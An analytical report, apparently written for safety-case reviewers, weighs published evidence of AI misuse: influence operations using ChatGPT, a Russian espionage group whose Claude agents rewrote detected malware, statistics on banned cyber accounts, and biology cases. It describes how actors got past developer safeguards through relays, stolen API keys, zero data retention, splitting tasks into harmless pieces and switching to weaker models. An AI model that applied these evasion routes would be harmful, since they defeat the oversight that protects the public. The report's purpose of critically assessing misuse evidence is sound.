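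The evidence about who employed the operators is weaker. They asked ChatGPT "far more" about Politology than about any other Russian organisation. Politology is reportedly a successor to influence operations associated with Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. People might ask a lot about their employer, but also about a rival or a client. OpenAI described possible connections and did not attribute the campaign to a specific actor. A month later, BlackSeaNews reported in *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту, спрямовану на школи в Еквадорі* that Politology had run the campaign, and presented this as the researchers' finding. A reviewer who relied on that article would record a possible connection in the register as a fact.

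The Category 5 rating comes from an episode in Peru. The operators reported that in May 2026 they had sent schools an email in the name of Lima's regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that a Peruvian news outlet then reported that a school had held such an event. It adds that after a Polish outlet also covered the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera.

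Anyone can check the press coverage and the politician's response. It is much harder to check whether the email caused the event, because the account of the email comes from the operators. They also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". A Peruvian school seems unlikely to have chosen Bandera by chance, which counts in favour of their story, but the operators could have read about the event and then claimed it. It would help to know whether they described the email to their superior before any news outlet covered the event, because then they could not have taken the idea from the news.

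If the email turned out to be invented, the reason for the Category 5 rating would largely disappear. There would still be good evidence that other fakes had spread. Johnson describes a March fact-check of a video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May, the Bolivian government officially denied a fake recording's claim that it was about to cut off La Paz's water supply.

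The Iranian operation in the same post is stronger evidence against a premise that influence operations using AI never get beyond Category 3, even though OpenAI rated it lower. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or syndicated under the false names. The articles are public, so this part of the case does not depend on what the operators said. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the operation's social media comments, which drew little engagement, Category 2.

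The Iranian case may also be better evidence of uplift. OpenAI thought that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI did more than save the Iranians effort. In his view, it helped them write English that legitimate outlets accepted, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years ago. The Russians mainly saved office work. A reviewer who treated the impact rating as a measure of AI's contribution would rank the two cases in the wrong order.

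Both operations had been under way for some time before OpenAI published its post. The fact-check in Ecuador came out about seven months before the post, and Antoniuk dates the first known Iranian article to July 2025, fifteen months before it. A reviewer who checked the Category 3 premise against OpenAI's reports in the summer of 2026 would have found no evidence against it, though it was already false.

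### GTG-20006

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's name for the Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents rewrote its malware whenever security products detected it. The group's targets included government, military and diplomatic bodies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, as well as drone manufacturers and people connected to US foreign policy. Anthropic relied much less on the group's own account of its work in this case, because Claude did a good deal of that work.

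The group had Claude run commands on victims' systems, collect passwords and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic's records presumably include some of what those systems sent back, so they are more like a log of the attack than a description of it. Anthropic reports that the group took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

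To reach some of its targets, the group broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels. Microsoft described this part of the operation in July 2026, about two months before Anthropic's report. Someone maintaining a premise about how such groups reach travelling officials could therefore have updated it in July without waiting for Anthropic.

Anthropic infers the identity of the group, GTG-20006, from one operator's language and the group's methods and choice of targets. It says its attribution is "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. This is a weaker claim than saying that GTG-20006 is Midnight Blizzard.

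Anthropic warns in the same report that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, so the attribution depends more on the choice of targets. Ukrainian officials and drone suppliers are natural targets for a Russian intelligence service. The North African authority and a shipping-related government body in Southeast Asia are less obvious ones, though intelligence services have many interests.

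Anthropic also infers that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because a group can now replace its malware as soon as a security product detects it. Anthropic observed a system designed to do this, but it qualifies the broader claim that attackers can outpace defenders with "at least in theory". Testing that claim would require knowing how long each rebuilt tool lasted before someone detected it again.

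Anthropic's account of this group contains almost no boasts, but the ShinyHunters case in the same report contains some, such as the operators' claim that they could control the charging current of electric vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic reports this as a claim, and a reviewer should record it as one in the register.

Premise B is that a campaign which breaks into ten or more organisations needs at least two people with professional hacking experience. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted in planning, reconnaissance or live operations. That count may include organisations the group never broke into, so it does not show that the campaign reached the premise's threshold of ten. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* makes a stronger claim than Anthropic does,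 saying that the campaign "hit more than 20 government and defense organizations".

The group probably broke into at least ten organisations, since the eight that lost mail, the three hotel WiFi companies and the North African authority make twelve if none is counted twice. But premise B also depends on how many people did the work and what they could already do. CyberScoop describes a single actor with the handle "JackPoterz", whereas Anthropic calls this person "one of the operators", which implies at least two. If the operators belonged to Midnight Blizzard, they probably also had professional experience.

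GTG-20006 therefore does not refute premise B, even though Anthropic seems to include it among the campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. It counts more directly against another premise, that skilled people have to spend time replacing a group's malware once defenders can recognise it. A cyber safety case may assume this without stating it.

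## Reading counts and trends in a sample of banned accounts

Showing how common a kind of misuse is, or whether it is spreading, requires counts rather than single cases such as GTG-20006. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published counts for 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Two results from this sample bear directly on premises about attackers. The share of accounts rated medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second, and an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to risk. Both results may be right, but either could also come from how accounts got into the sample.

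### How Anthropic chose the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its threat intelligence team's investigations. It banned other accounts for cyber misuse in the same year, but Guru and colleagues kept only those they knew enough about to classify. They summarised what each account had done, picked out the methods in the summary, and matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that groups attackers' behaviour into tactics (aims such as stealing passwords) and techniques (ways of achieving those aims). The accounts yielded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

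An observation seems to be one technique that one account used, not one attack. The 13,873 observations across 832 accounts average about 17 per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques per account. An account that broke into fifty companies by the same method would probably add no more observations than an account that tried it once. Guru and colleagues also use "account" and "actor" interchangeably, although one person can hold several accounts and several people can share one.

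The sample probably overrepresents people who used Claude at length, because accounts needed enough detail to be classified. An account that Anthropic banned after three messages would contain little detail.

### The risk score

Each account received a score from 0 to 100, which Anthropic calls the AI Risk Enablement Score. Guru and colleagues calculate it by adding three components.

| Component | Points | What it covers |
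|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the intent is, technical skill, signals from threat intelligence, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model can help with the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential effects, based on safety classifiers and investigators' judgement |

Claude grades each account's technical skill based on the account's prompts and tools. Accounts get the most interface points if they reach the model through an API or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because both make attacks easier to automate. Classifiers are programs that label conversations as harmful or harmless.

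Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the product is zero if any of the three is zero. This makes sense for estimating whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, even when one component is missing or unclear. In one of their examples, someone with obvious criminal intent has used Claude to write working malware, but investigators know of no victim. With invented scores of 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, multiplication gives zero and addition gives 60. In their other example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces an attack program that can spread by itself. The user means no harm, but Anthropic would still want to know about the program.

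Because the component scores are added together, very different accounts can get the same total. A score of 60 could belong to the malware author with no known victim or to someone with 20 points in each component. Guru and colleagues warn that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't measure uplift, since nobody tested what the same people could do without Claude.

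The scores sort accounts into low, medium, high and critical risk. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches, reused 793 of the accounts and found that fewer than 1%, or at most seven, were high or critical. Unless the 39 accounts from the final month were very unusual, "medium or above" therefore means medium in nearly every case, and the rise to 56.1% gives almost no information about the most dangerous actors.

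### What the accounts used Claude for

Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Guru and colleagues found that 560 accounts (67.3%) used it to develop malware, 64.7% used it to disguise files or code, and 84.4% used it for at least one method of evading defences.

Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised computer to others on the same network. An intruder on a receptionist's computer, for instance, may still need to reach the server that holds the payroll. These 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other activity was as strong a marker of a high score. Part of the difference may come from the scoring method, which gives lateral movement one of the highest weights.

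The choice of unit matters when such figures go into a register. Lateral movement appears in 6.5% of accounts but makes up 0.7% of observations. Someone who quoted 0.7% as the share of attackers using lateral movement would understate that share about ninefold.

Neither figure shows how many attackers use AI for lateral movement. Perhaps few do, or perhaps Anthropic misses many of the accounts that do, because a request for help logging in to another machine can look like ordinary IT work. Anthropic may instead be especially good at spotting these accounts, because an intruder inside a network is more alarming than someone writing a script. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 6.5%.

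The number of techniques an account used is also a poor guide to how dangerous it was. GTG-1002, the suspected state-sponsored group whose largely autonomous attacks Anthropic described in November 2025, received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to how it used Claude Code to link the stages of an attack and carry them out. ATT&CK has no code for this behavior.

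### How much of the trend could come from detection

Guru and colleagues conclude that the population of AI-enabled actors is growing and "drifting towards the riskiest activities". They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in the share of accounts at medium risk or above. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, reports the rise without this caveat.

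It is possible to calculate how large a change in detection would explain the whole rise. The calculation is easier with odds than with percentages. The odds are the number of higher-risk accounts for each low-risk account:

First six months: 0.335 / 0.665 = 0.504

Second six months: 0.561 / 0.439 = 1.278

Increase: 1.278 / 0.504 = 2.54

The sample had about one higher-risk account for every two low-risk ones in the first six months, and about five for every four in the second.

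Now suppose that there are really *H* higher-risk accounts and *L* low-risk accounts, and that their chances of entering the sample are *p* and *q*. The sample then contains *H* × *p* higher-risk accounts and *L* × *q* low-risk ones, so

odds in the sample = (H / L) × (p / q)

The first factor, *H* / *L*, is the real odds. The second, *p* / *q*, is the relative inclusion, which is how many times as likely a higher-risk account is to enter the sample as a low-risk one. The odds in the sample rose 2.54-fold, so if the real odds stayed the same, the relative inclusion must have risen by the same factor.

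With invented numbers, this can happen in two quite different ways.

| Period | Real accounts (higher-risk / low-risk) | Chance of inclusion (higher-risk / low-risk) | Accounts in sample (higher-risk / low-risk) | Higher-risk share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 1,000 / 2,000 | 10% / 10% | 100 / 200 | 33% |
| Second six months, if Anthropic finds more higher-risk accounts | 1,000 / 2,000 | 25% / 10% | 250 / 200 | 56% |
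| Second six months, if fewer low-risk accounts qualify | 1,000 / 2,000 | 10% / 4% | 100 / 80 | 56% |

The attackers are the same in every row, but the percentages nearly match the published ones. In the last row, Anthropic is no better at finding dangerous accounts. It might be banning minor offenders sooner, before they leave enough material to classify.

A smaller change in relative inclusion would explain part of the rise. If relative inclusion rose 1.5-fold, the real odds would still have risen by a factor of 2.54 / 1.5, or about 1.7. If it tripled, the real odds would have fallen.

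### Whether such a change is plausible

Anthropic changed its detection during the study. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published in November 2025, during the second six months, reports that the company expanded its detection and developed better classifiers in response to the threat from attacks like GTG-1002's. The company was also working on ways to detect large, distributed attacks. Improvements aimed at serious attackers would raise relative inclusion, though nobody outside the company knows by how much.

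The overall number of bans changed too, rising every six months. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for January to June 2025 on its Transparency Hub, a page of company statistics. The January update from Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the following six months, and in July Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The 2025 page describes bans for breaking the usage policy, while the later pages also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, so some of the increase may come from counting more kinds of violation.

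These totals cover bans for every reason, with no separate figure for cyber misuse, so they can't supply the denominator that the study lacks. The 832 accounts are fewer than one in 1,700 of the accounts Anthropic banned over the study year. Most of the other bans may have had nothing to do with hacking, so that ratio can't be used to estimate what share of malicious hackers the study covers. The totals do show that enforcement was far from steady.

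The scores could also have risen without any change in who entered the sample. Safety classifiers contribute to the impact score, and Verizon lists the "number of detection hits" among the signals Anthropic uses to rate an actor. If Anthropic scored the later accounts with better classifiers, the same behaviour could have received a higher score. An actor who switched to a more capable model could have scored higher for the same requests, because the vulnerability component covers how much the model can help. The cutoff between low and medium risk divides the sample roughly in half, so even a small general rise in scores could have moved many accounts across it.

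The techniques changed only modestly. Guru and colleagues found that use of Claude to look for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% between the two periods, and use to automate data theft rose by 6.2%. Work on malware and other tools fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. This fits their view that attackers are using AI later in an attack. But the shifts look small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of higher-risk accounts, so something besides the choice of techniques probably pushed the scores up.

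There is also some evidence that the increase is not just an artefact. If Anthropic had only begun to learn more about each account, it would probably have recorded more techniques per account, but the median was 16 in both periods. Anthropic's September 2026 cases point towards more use of AI during live attacks, although the company chose those cases because they were notable. Some real increase seems likely, but its size is unknown, so a register should not give 1.7 as the rate at which attackers became more dangerous.

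Anthropic could narrow the uncertainty by publishing:

- the number of accounts it banned for cyber misuse in each period, and how many it left out of the study for lack of detail
- the share of higher-risk accounts in each month, since a jump just after the classifiers changed would suggest better detection, while a steady climb from spring 2025 would be harder to explain that way
- the trend among accounts it found through outside tips, which depend less on its classifiers
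- the results of running the same classifiers and scoring method on activity from both periods

The most convincing test would be to score a random sample of all accounts from each period in the same way. Higher-risk and low-risk accounts would then have the same chance of inclusion. Misuse is rare, so the sample would have to be very large, and investigators would still have to recognise the misuse in it.

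### Whether skill still predicts risk

To test whether skilled attackers are riskier, Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score and calculated its correlation with the remaining score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.08, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the remaining score.

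Based on this finding, the law firm Mishcon de Reya advises organisations to revisit the assumption that unsophisticated attackers pose limited risk, in its briefing *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The finding would also undermine any safety case premise that only experts need monitoring.

But a correlation in a selected sample can differ from the one in the wider population. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits people who are good at either academic work or sport. Students who are bad at sport must have got in for their academic ability, so the two abilities are negatively correlated among students even if they are unrelated among applicants.

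This is Berkson's bias, which Berkson described in 1946. It has misled researchers. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a medical paper that used autopsy data to claim that people with hardened arteries were less likely to have cancer. Two critics showed that the diseases' different risks of death alone could produce this pattern, even if the diseases were unrelated among the living.

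Something similar could happen with banned accounts. Anthropic is more likely to notice an account that does something dangerous. A skilled user may also be more likely to enter the sample, because detailed technical requests give investigators more to classify. The sample would then leave out most accounts whose users are unskilled and do nothing dangerous. The numbers below are also invented.

| Type of account | Real accounts | Chance of inclusion | Accounts in sample |
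|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, low risk | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| Unskilled, higher risk | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Skilled, low risk | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Skilled, higher risk | 100 | 50% | 50 |

In the full population, 25% of unskilled accounts and 50% of skilled accounts are higher-risk, so skill is a useful warning sign. In the sample, the figures are 63% for unskilled accounts and 50% for skilled ones. The correlation between skill and higher risk is 0.22 in the population but −0.12 in the sample, so a reader who saw only the sample would wrongly conclude that unskilled users are the greater danger.

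Milder selection weakens the relationship without reversing it. If 30% of the unskilled, low-risk accounts entered the sample instead of 10%, 36% of unskilled accounts in the sample would be higher-risk, compared with 50% of skilled ones. The difference would shrink from 25 percentage points to 14. Selection could have weakened a stronger correlation to Anthropic's 0.28 in the same way.

Selection could also push the correlation up. Skilled attackers may hide well enough that Anthropic notices them only when they attempt something serious. If 10% of the skilled, low-risk accounts and 50% of every other type entered the sample, 83% of the skilled accounts in it would be higher-risk, and skill would look more important than it is. Mishcon de Reya suggests that the most sophisticated actors may avoid Anthropic's models altogether. Their absence would not by itself distort the relationship if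 low-risk and higher-risk experts stayed away at the same rate, but nobody knows whether they do.

Berkson's bias may also explain why accounts that used only the chat interface had about the same risk scores as those that used only Claude Code or the API. Using Claude Code or the API adds points to the score, so the chat-only accounts must have scored higher on other factors. Perhaps Anthropic tends to notice chat-only accounts when something else about them is alarming. That would leave the harmless-looking ones out of the sample and make the interface seem not to matter.

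### Evidence that skill matters less

Several other results in the study support Guru and colleagues' conclusion. Anthropic reports that the least-skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a smaller gap than one might expect between beginners and experts. Guru and colleagues also saw more low- and mid-skill actors using Claude in live operations in the second six months.

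The way Claude graded skill also supports their case. Claude considered the operator's ability, how much expertise the work required, and whether the tools were custom-made. The last two partly describe the attack, which also determines much of the risk score. This overlap should make skill and risk look more closely related than they are, yet the correlation was only 0.28.

On the other hand, inaccurate grades would make the relationship look weaker than it is. If only half of the variation in Claude's grades reflected real differences in skill, and the rest was random error, the true correlation would be 0.28 / √0.5, or about 0.40. Any error in the risk scores, which this calculation assumes have none, would raise the estimate further. A test in which human experts graded some of the same accounts without seeing Claude's grades would help a reviewer judge how accurate those grades are.

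Guru and colleagues also checked how the rankings changed when they removed skill from the score. The six highest-ranked accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (rank correlation 0.96). But skill is only one of several items in a component worth 35 points out of 100, so removing it would not change most rankings much even if skill mattered a great deal in real attacks.

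Individual cases may be better evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes two people in Hunan, China, whom Anthropic identified as undergraduates. They ran groups of AI agents against roughly fifty organisations and retrieved citizen records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. If neither had professional hacking experience and they broke into at least ten of the fifty, the case would refute premise B, which says that a campaign of that size needs at least two people with such experience. However, they may have broken into fewer than ten, and undergraduates can be accomplished hackers.

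### Which claims need a denominator

Some claims hold however many cases Anthropic missed, while others depend on knowing how the sample relates to the accounts outside it.

| Claim | Does it need a denominator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have used Claude for every ATT&CK tactic. | No | One correctly classified account for each tactic is enough. |
| At least 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement during the year. | No | Accounts that Anthropic missed can only raise the number. |
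| Some low-skill actors have used Claude in live operations. | No | A few cases are enough, if the evidence of low skill is sound. |
| More attackers use AI than a year ago. | Yes | Better detection can raise the number of bans by itself. |
| Few attackers use AI for lateral movement. | Yes | Anthropic may be unusually bad at noticing it. |
| A growing share of AI-enabled attackers are higher-risk. | Yes, for both periods | Relative inclusion may have changed. |
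| Skill barely predicts risk among attackers. | Yes, for each combination of skill and risk | Selection can weaken, reverse or strengthen the correlation. |

The denominator could be the number of cyber bans in each period rather than a count of every attacker. With that number and scores for a random sample of the banned accounts, a reviewer could say whether banned accounts had become riskier. Extending that finding to attackers Anthropic never detected would require other evidence.

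A later edition of the study could be harder to compare with this one. Guru and colleagues used their results to update Anthropic's classifiers to catch more of the highest-risk actors. If the new classifiers work, the share of higher-risk accounts among those Anthropic bans should rise next year even if attackers don't change their behavior.

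## Finding what the developer could not see

Even if Anthropic published details of every account it banned, much misuse would be missing. Some never reaches the company's servers, and some arrives under another customer's name or in pieces that look harmless. Published cases document six such gaps. Victims, security firms and other developers see different parts of the same operations, so their evidence can sometimes fill the gaps.

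### Models that the developer does not run

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so no developer receives the prompts. Anthropic came across one such system only because its builder had also used Claude. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, was building a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. Claude helped design and write the software, but the finished platform runs entirely on local models.

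Anthropic's ban therefore stopped the consultant's design work but not the platform. Anthropic knows that the platform can write an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and that the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from that function. It can't know how many dossiers the platform has produced, because those requests never reach Claude. Anthropic cites Human Rights Watch on the abduction of opposition figures by Malian security services. This is evidence of how the platform's owner might use it, but it doesn't show that the platform was involved in the abductions.

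An actor can also divide the work among several companies' models. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who had been told everyone on the service was human. A small model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make video calls, and an image model produced profile pictures. The company behind the image model would have seen only requests for portraits. Even in Claude's conversations, the instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

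Developers can close part of this gap by warning each other. After OpenAI told Anthropic about an actor who had returned to OpenAI's platform, Anthropic found an operation that mass-produced political posts in Kenya.

### Relays and stolen keys

A reseller relay passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts that hide the customers' identities. The developer can then mistake a dozen unrelated people for one customer, or one person for many. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a China-linked group using a relay tool that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. None of the three companies could work out the size of such a group from its own count of banned accounts.

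Relays also make it harder to tell which model someone meant to use. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days without telling them. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person and believed they were using Kimi. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" but gave its customers a different model. A reviewer should therefore be wary of any premise about which models attackers prefer, whether it rests on a developer's records or on what attackers say they use.

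An attacker using a stolen API key looks to the developer like the customer who owns it. The French-speaking activist Anthropic calls GTG-50029 used stolen keys for a month-long campaign, mixing their own requests with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic eventually identified 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14 of them. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one target, a platform for managing political campaigns. They also used Claude to build a service that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

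The case appears to refute premise B. Under the register entry, the premise fails if a single person runs one campaign that breaks into ten or more organisations, and Anthropic describes the activist as "a single French-speaking actor". A reviewer might still ask how Anthropic knows only one person was involved, because stolen keys can hide how many people are using them and Anthropic's heading for the case uses the plural "hacktivists".

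Stolen keys can also distort studies of banned accounts. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account belonged to the victim, so a study that counts accounts could miss the attackers or mistake the victim for an attacker.

### Missing conversations and divided work

Under zero data retention, the developer does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers. Businesses that handle confidential data have good reasons to want this. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but an investigator who becomes suspicious a month later cannot read the conversation. The arrangement helped conceal the research platform in the first of Anthropic's biology cases.

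In other cases the developer has the conversations but cannot easily see what connects them. An Iranian actor used free accounts in 16 single-user organisations to build malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused 90% of the openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the actor broke the work into smaller tasks, so a reviewer who applied the 90% refusal rate to the whole operation would overestimate how much of it the safeguards had stopped.

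Some misuse consists of tasks that each look ordinary, so the user doesn't need to split it up deliberately to hide it. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and write tender documents, which together helped obtain goods for customers who probably included Russia's government and defence industry. The manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Without those briefings, Anthropic would have had much less evidence to distinguish this manager from any other buyer.

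### Anthropic's five biology cases

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. It believes no company had published such evidence about its own platform before. In all five cases, the users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and the research was dual-use, meaning it can serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions. It writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

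The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus, which means altering the virus to give it new or enhanced properties. The filter seems to have blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

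The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. Many of the scientists were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform used a zero data retention service to hide what they asked, but its developers also discussed their customers with Claude outside that service. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator regained access within days and was soon developing the platform under new identities, while its customers continued to reach Claude through companies with zero data retention. A register that listed this case as "disrupted in May" would therefore be out of date by June.

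In the second case, a researcher outside the United States was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. They exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using a rented US server and an anonymous email address. Filters on the stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher could use only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited, mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

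In the third case, a customer of a reseller relay used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, in about an hour. Anthropic's filters did not intervene because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and Anthropic traced the relay operator's logins to infrastructure shared with accounts it had already banned.

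The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins. One built a catalogue of venom compounds and a system for designing new ones, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and other drugs. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The filters let most of this work through because Anthropic designed them to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region. Someone doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule, and Anthropic might have had no clear grounds for a ban.

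Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The figure is a minimum because the search could include only users Anthropic could link to such institutions, and presumably only conversations it had kept. Multiplying the figure by twelve would not give a valid annual estimate, because research projects last for months or years and many would be counted repeatedly.

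Anthropic thinks the five cases show that state-linked dual-use research efforts routinely evade its controls. It says they are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The cases are relevant to premise C, about weapons biologists who use frontier models covertly, although Anthropic does not say that any of the five belonged to a weapons programme.

### How safeguards can move misuse elsewhere

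In the first biology case, the platform's developers had it send virologists' requests to other companies' more permissive models when Claude refused them. This is displacement, in which stronger safeguards on one model shift misuse to another. The Chinese developer Zhipu did something similar when it wanted to copy the hacking abilities of leading US models through illicit distillation. It first tried Claude Fable, whose safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model, expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

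After displacement, the first developer's reports improve even if total misuse stays the same. Adding up several developers' reports may not reveal this, because some companies detect more than others. Suppose that developer A detects half of the misuse on its models and developer B a tenth, and that there are 100 cases in a year, 80 on A's models and 20 on B's:

Before: 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1 = 42 known cases

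A then strengthens its safeguards, and 60 of its 80 cases move to B:

After: 20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.1 = 18 known cases

The number of known cases has fallen by more than half, but there are still 100 real ones.

Displacement can still reduce harm. The bird flu researcher had to settle for models that offered little help, and an actor who moves to a competitor's weaker model may have to do the same. For a safety case about A's model alone, the 60 departures could even count as a success, but they would not support a premise that fewer people are attempting attacks. The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding of no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, since attackers put off by the safeguards could have gone elsewhere.

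### What investigators outside the company can find

Security firms can study an attack without having the attacker's prompts. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported an exploit, a program that took advantage of a publicly unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The exploit let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack.

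Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw, though it did not believe the model was Gemini. It based this conclusion partly on the exploit code, which had textbook formatting, many teaching-style comments and a severity rating that a model appeared to have made up. Google also considered that the flaw came from a programmer's mistaken assumption about what to trust, a type of error that conventional scanning tools tend to miss and language models are good at spotting.

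The comments and the invented rating are good evidence that a model wrote the program. They are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. The type of flaw slightly supports Google's argument, but skilled people find such flaws too. Who found the flaw matters for premise A, which would fail if a model had supplied an attacker with a flaw that no public source contained.

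Anthropic has more direct evidence on that point. It saw the group in Hunan, which included two undergraduates, use Claude to search a major security product for weaknesses. The search turned up several previously unknown flaws, which the group confirmed in its own lab. One of the students had interned at a security company, which makes the group a poor example of what novices can do.

Outside evidence can also complete a case that a developer has seen in part. Paganini (2026), in *Hackers Hijack Hotel Wi-Fi to Steal Microsoft 365 Credentials*, reported the security firm ReliaQuest's finding that attackers had taken over WiFi equipment at hotels and conference centres and were sending guests to fake Microsoft login pages. A few days later Microsoft (2026) published its own investigation, attributing the attacks to part of the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. It had noticed that many of the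 affected networks used similar equipment and suspected that the attackers had got into a shared service, but did not yet know how. In September Anthropic supplied a likely answer with its account of GTG-20006's break-ins at hotel WiFi companies.

But the two companies' evidence is not fully independent. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so its statement that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations may partly reflect those companies' records. Microsoft also had some evidence of its own, including a malicious script whose detailed comments suggested that AI might have helped write it. The attribution could also be circular, because the public reporting that Anthropic found consistent with its own findings may include Microsoft's. A reviewer can be more confident about the hotel break-ins, which ReliaQuest reported first.

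In February 2026 the security firm ESET discovered PROMPTSPY, Android malware, among files that someone in Argentina had uploaded to a public malware-checking service. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and follows the model's instructions for staying open. A legitimate automation app could easily send the same kind of request. Because ESET had the malware itself, it could see that PROMPTSPY also recorded the screen and captured the phone's unlock code.

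ESET shared its findings with Google, which disabled the actor's assets and published a further analysis in May. The two companies differ on how flexible PROMPTSPY is. ESET says the malware's prompt is fixed, while Google found that the goal comes from a separate part of the program and concluded that the developers probably meant Gemini to do more. ESET had not seen PROMPTSPY on any device it monitors and warned that it might be only a proof of concept, though a website that probably distributed it suggests otherwise. The case shows that someone built such malware, but not that it has had any victims.

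Malware samples can also reveal the use of local models, which no developer would see. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) describes PromptLock, another ESET discovery, as ransomware that used local models to write its encryption scripts. Researchers at New York University later said they had built it as a prototype. Any register entry that listed PromptLock as a criminal attack would then have needed correcting.

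### Counting one source twice

The OECD's incident monitor also has an entry on PROMPTSPY, *Android Malware 'PromptSpy' Uses Google's Gemini AI for Persistence and Remote Access* (2026). The entry summarises the security researchers' discovery, so it does not count as a second detection.

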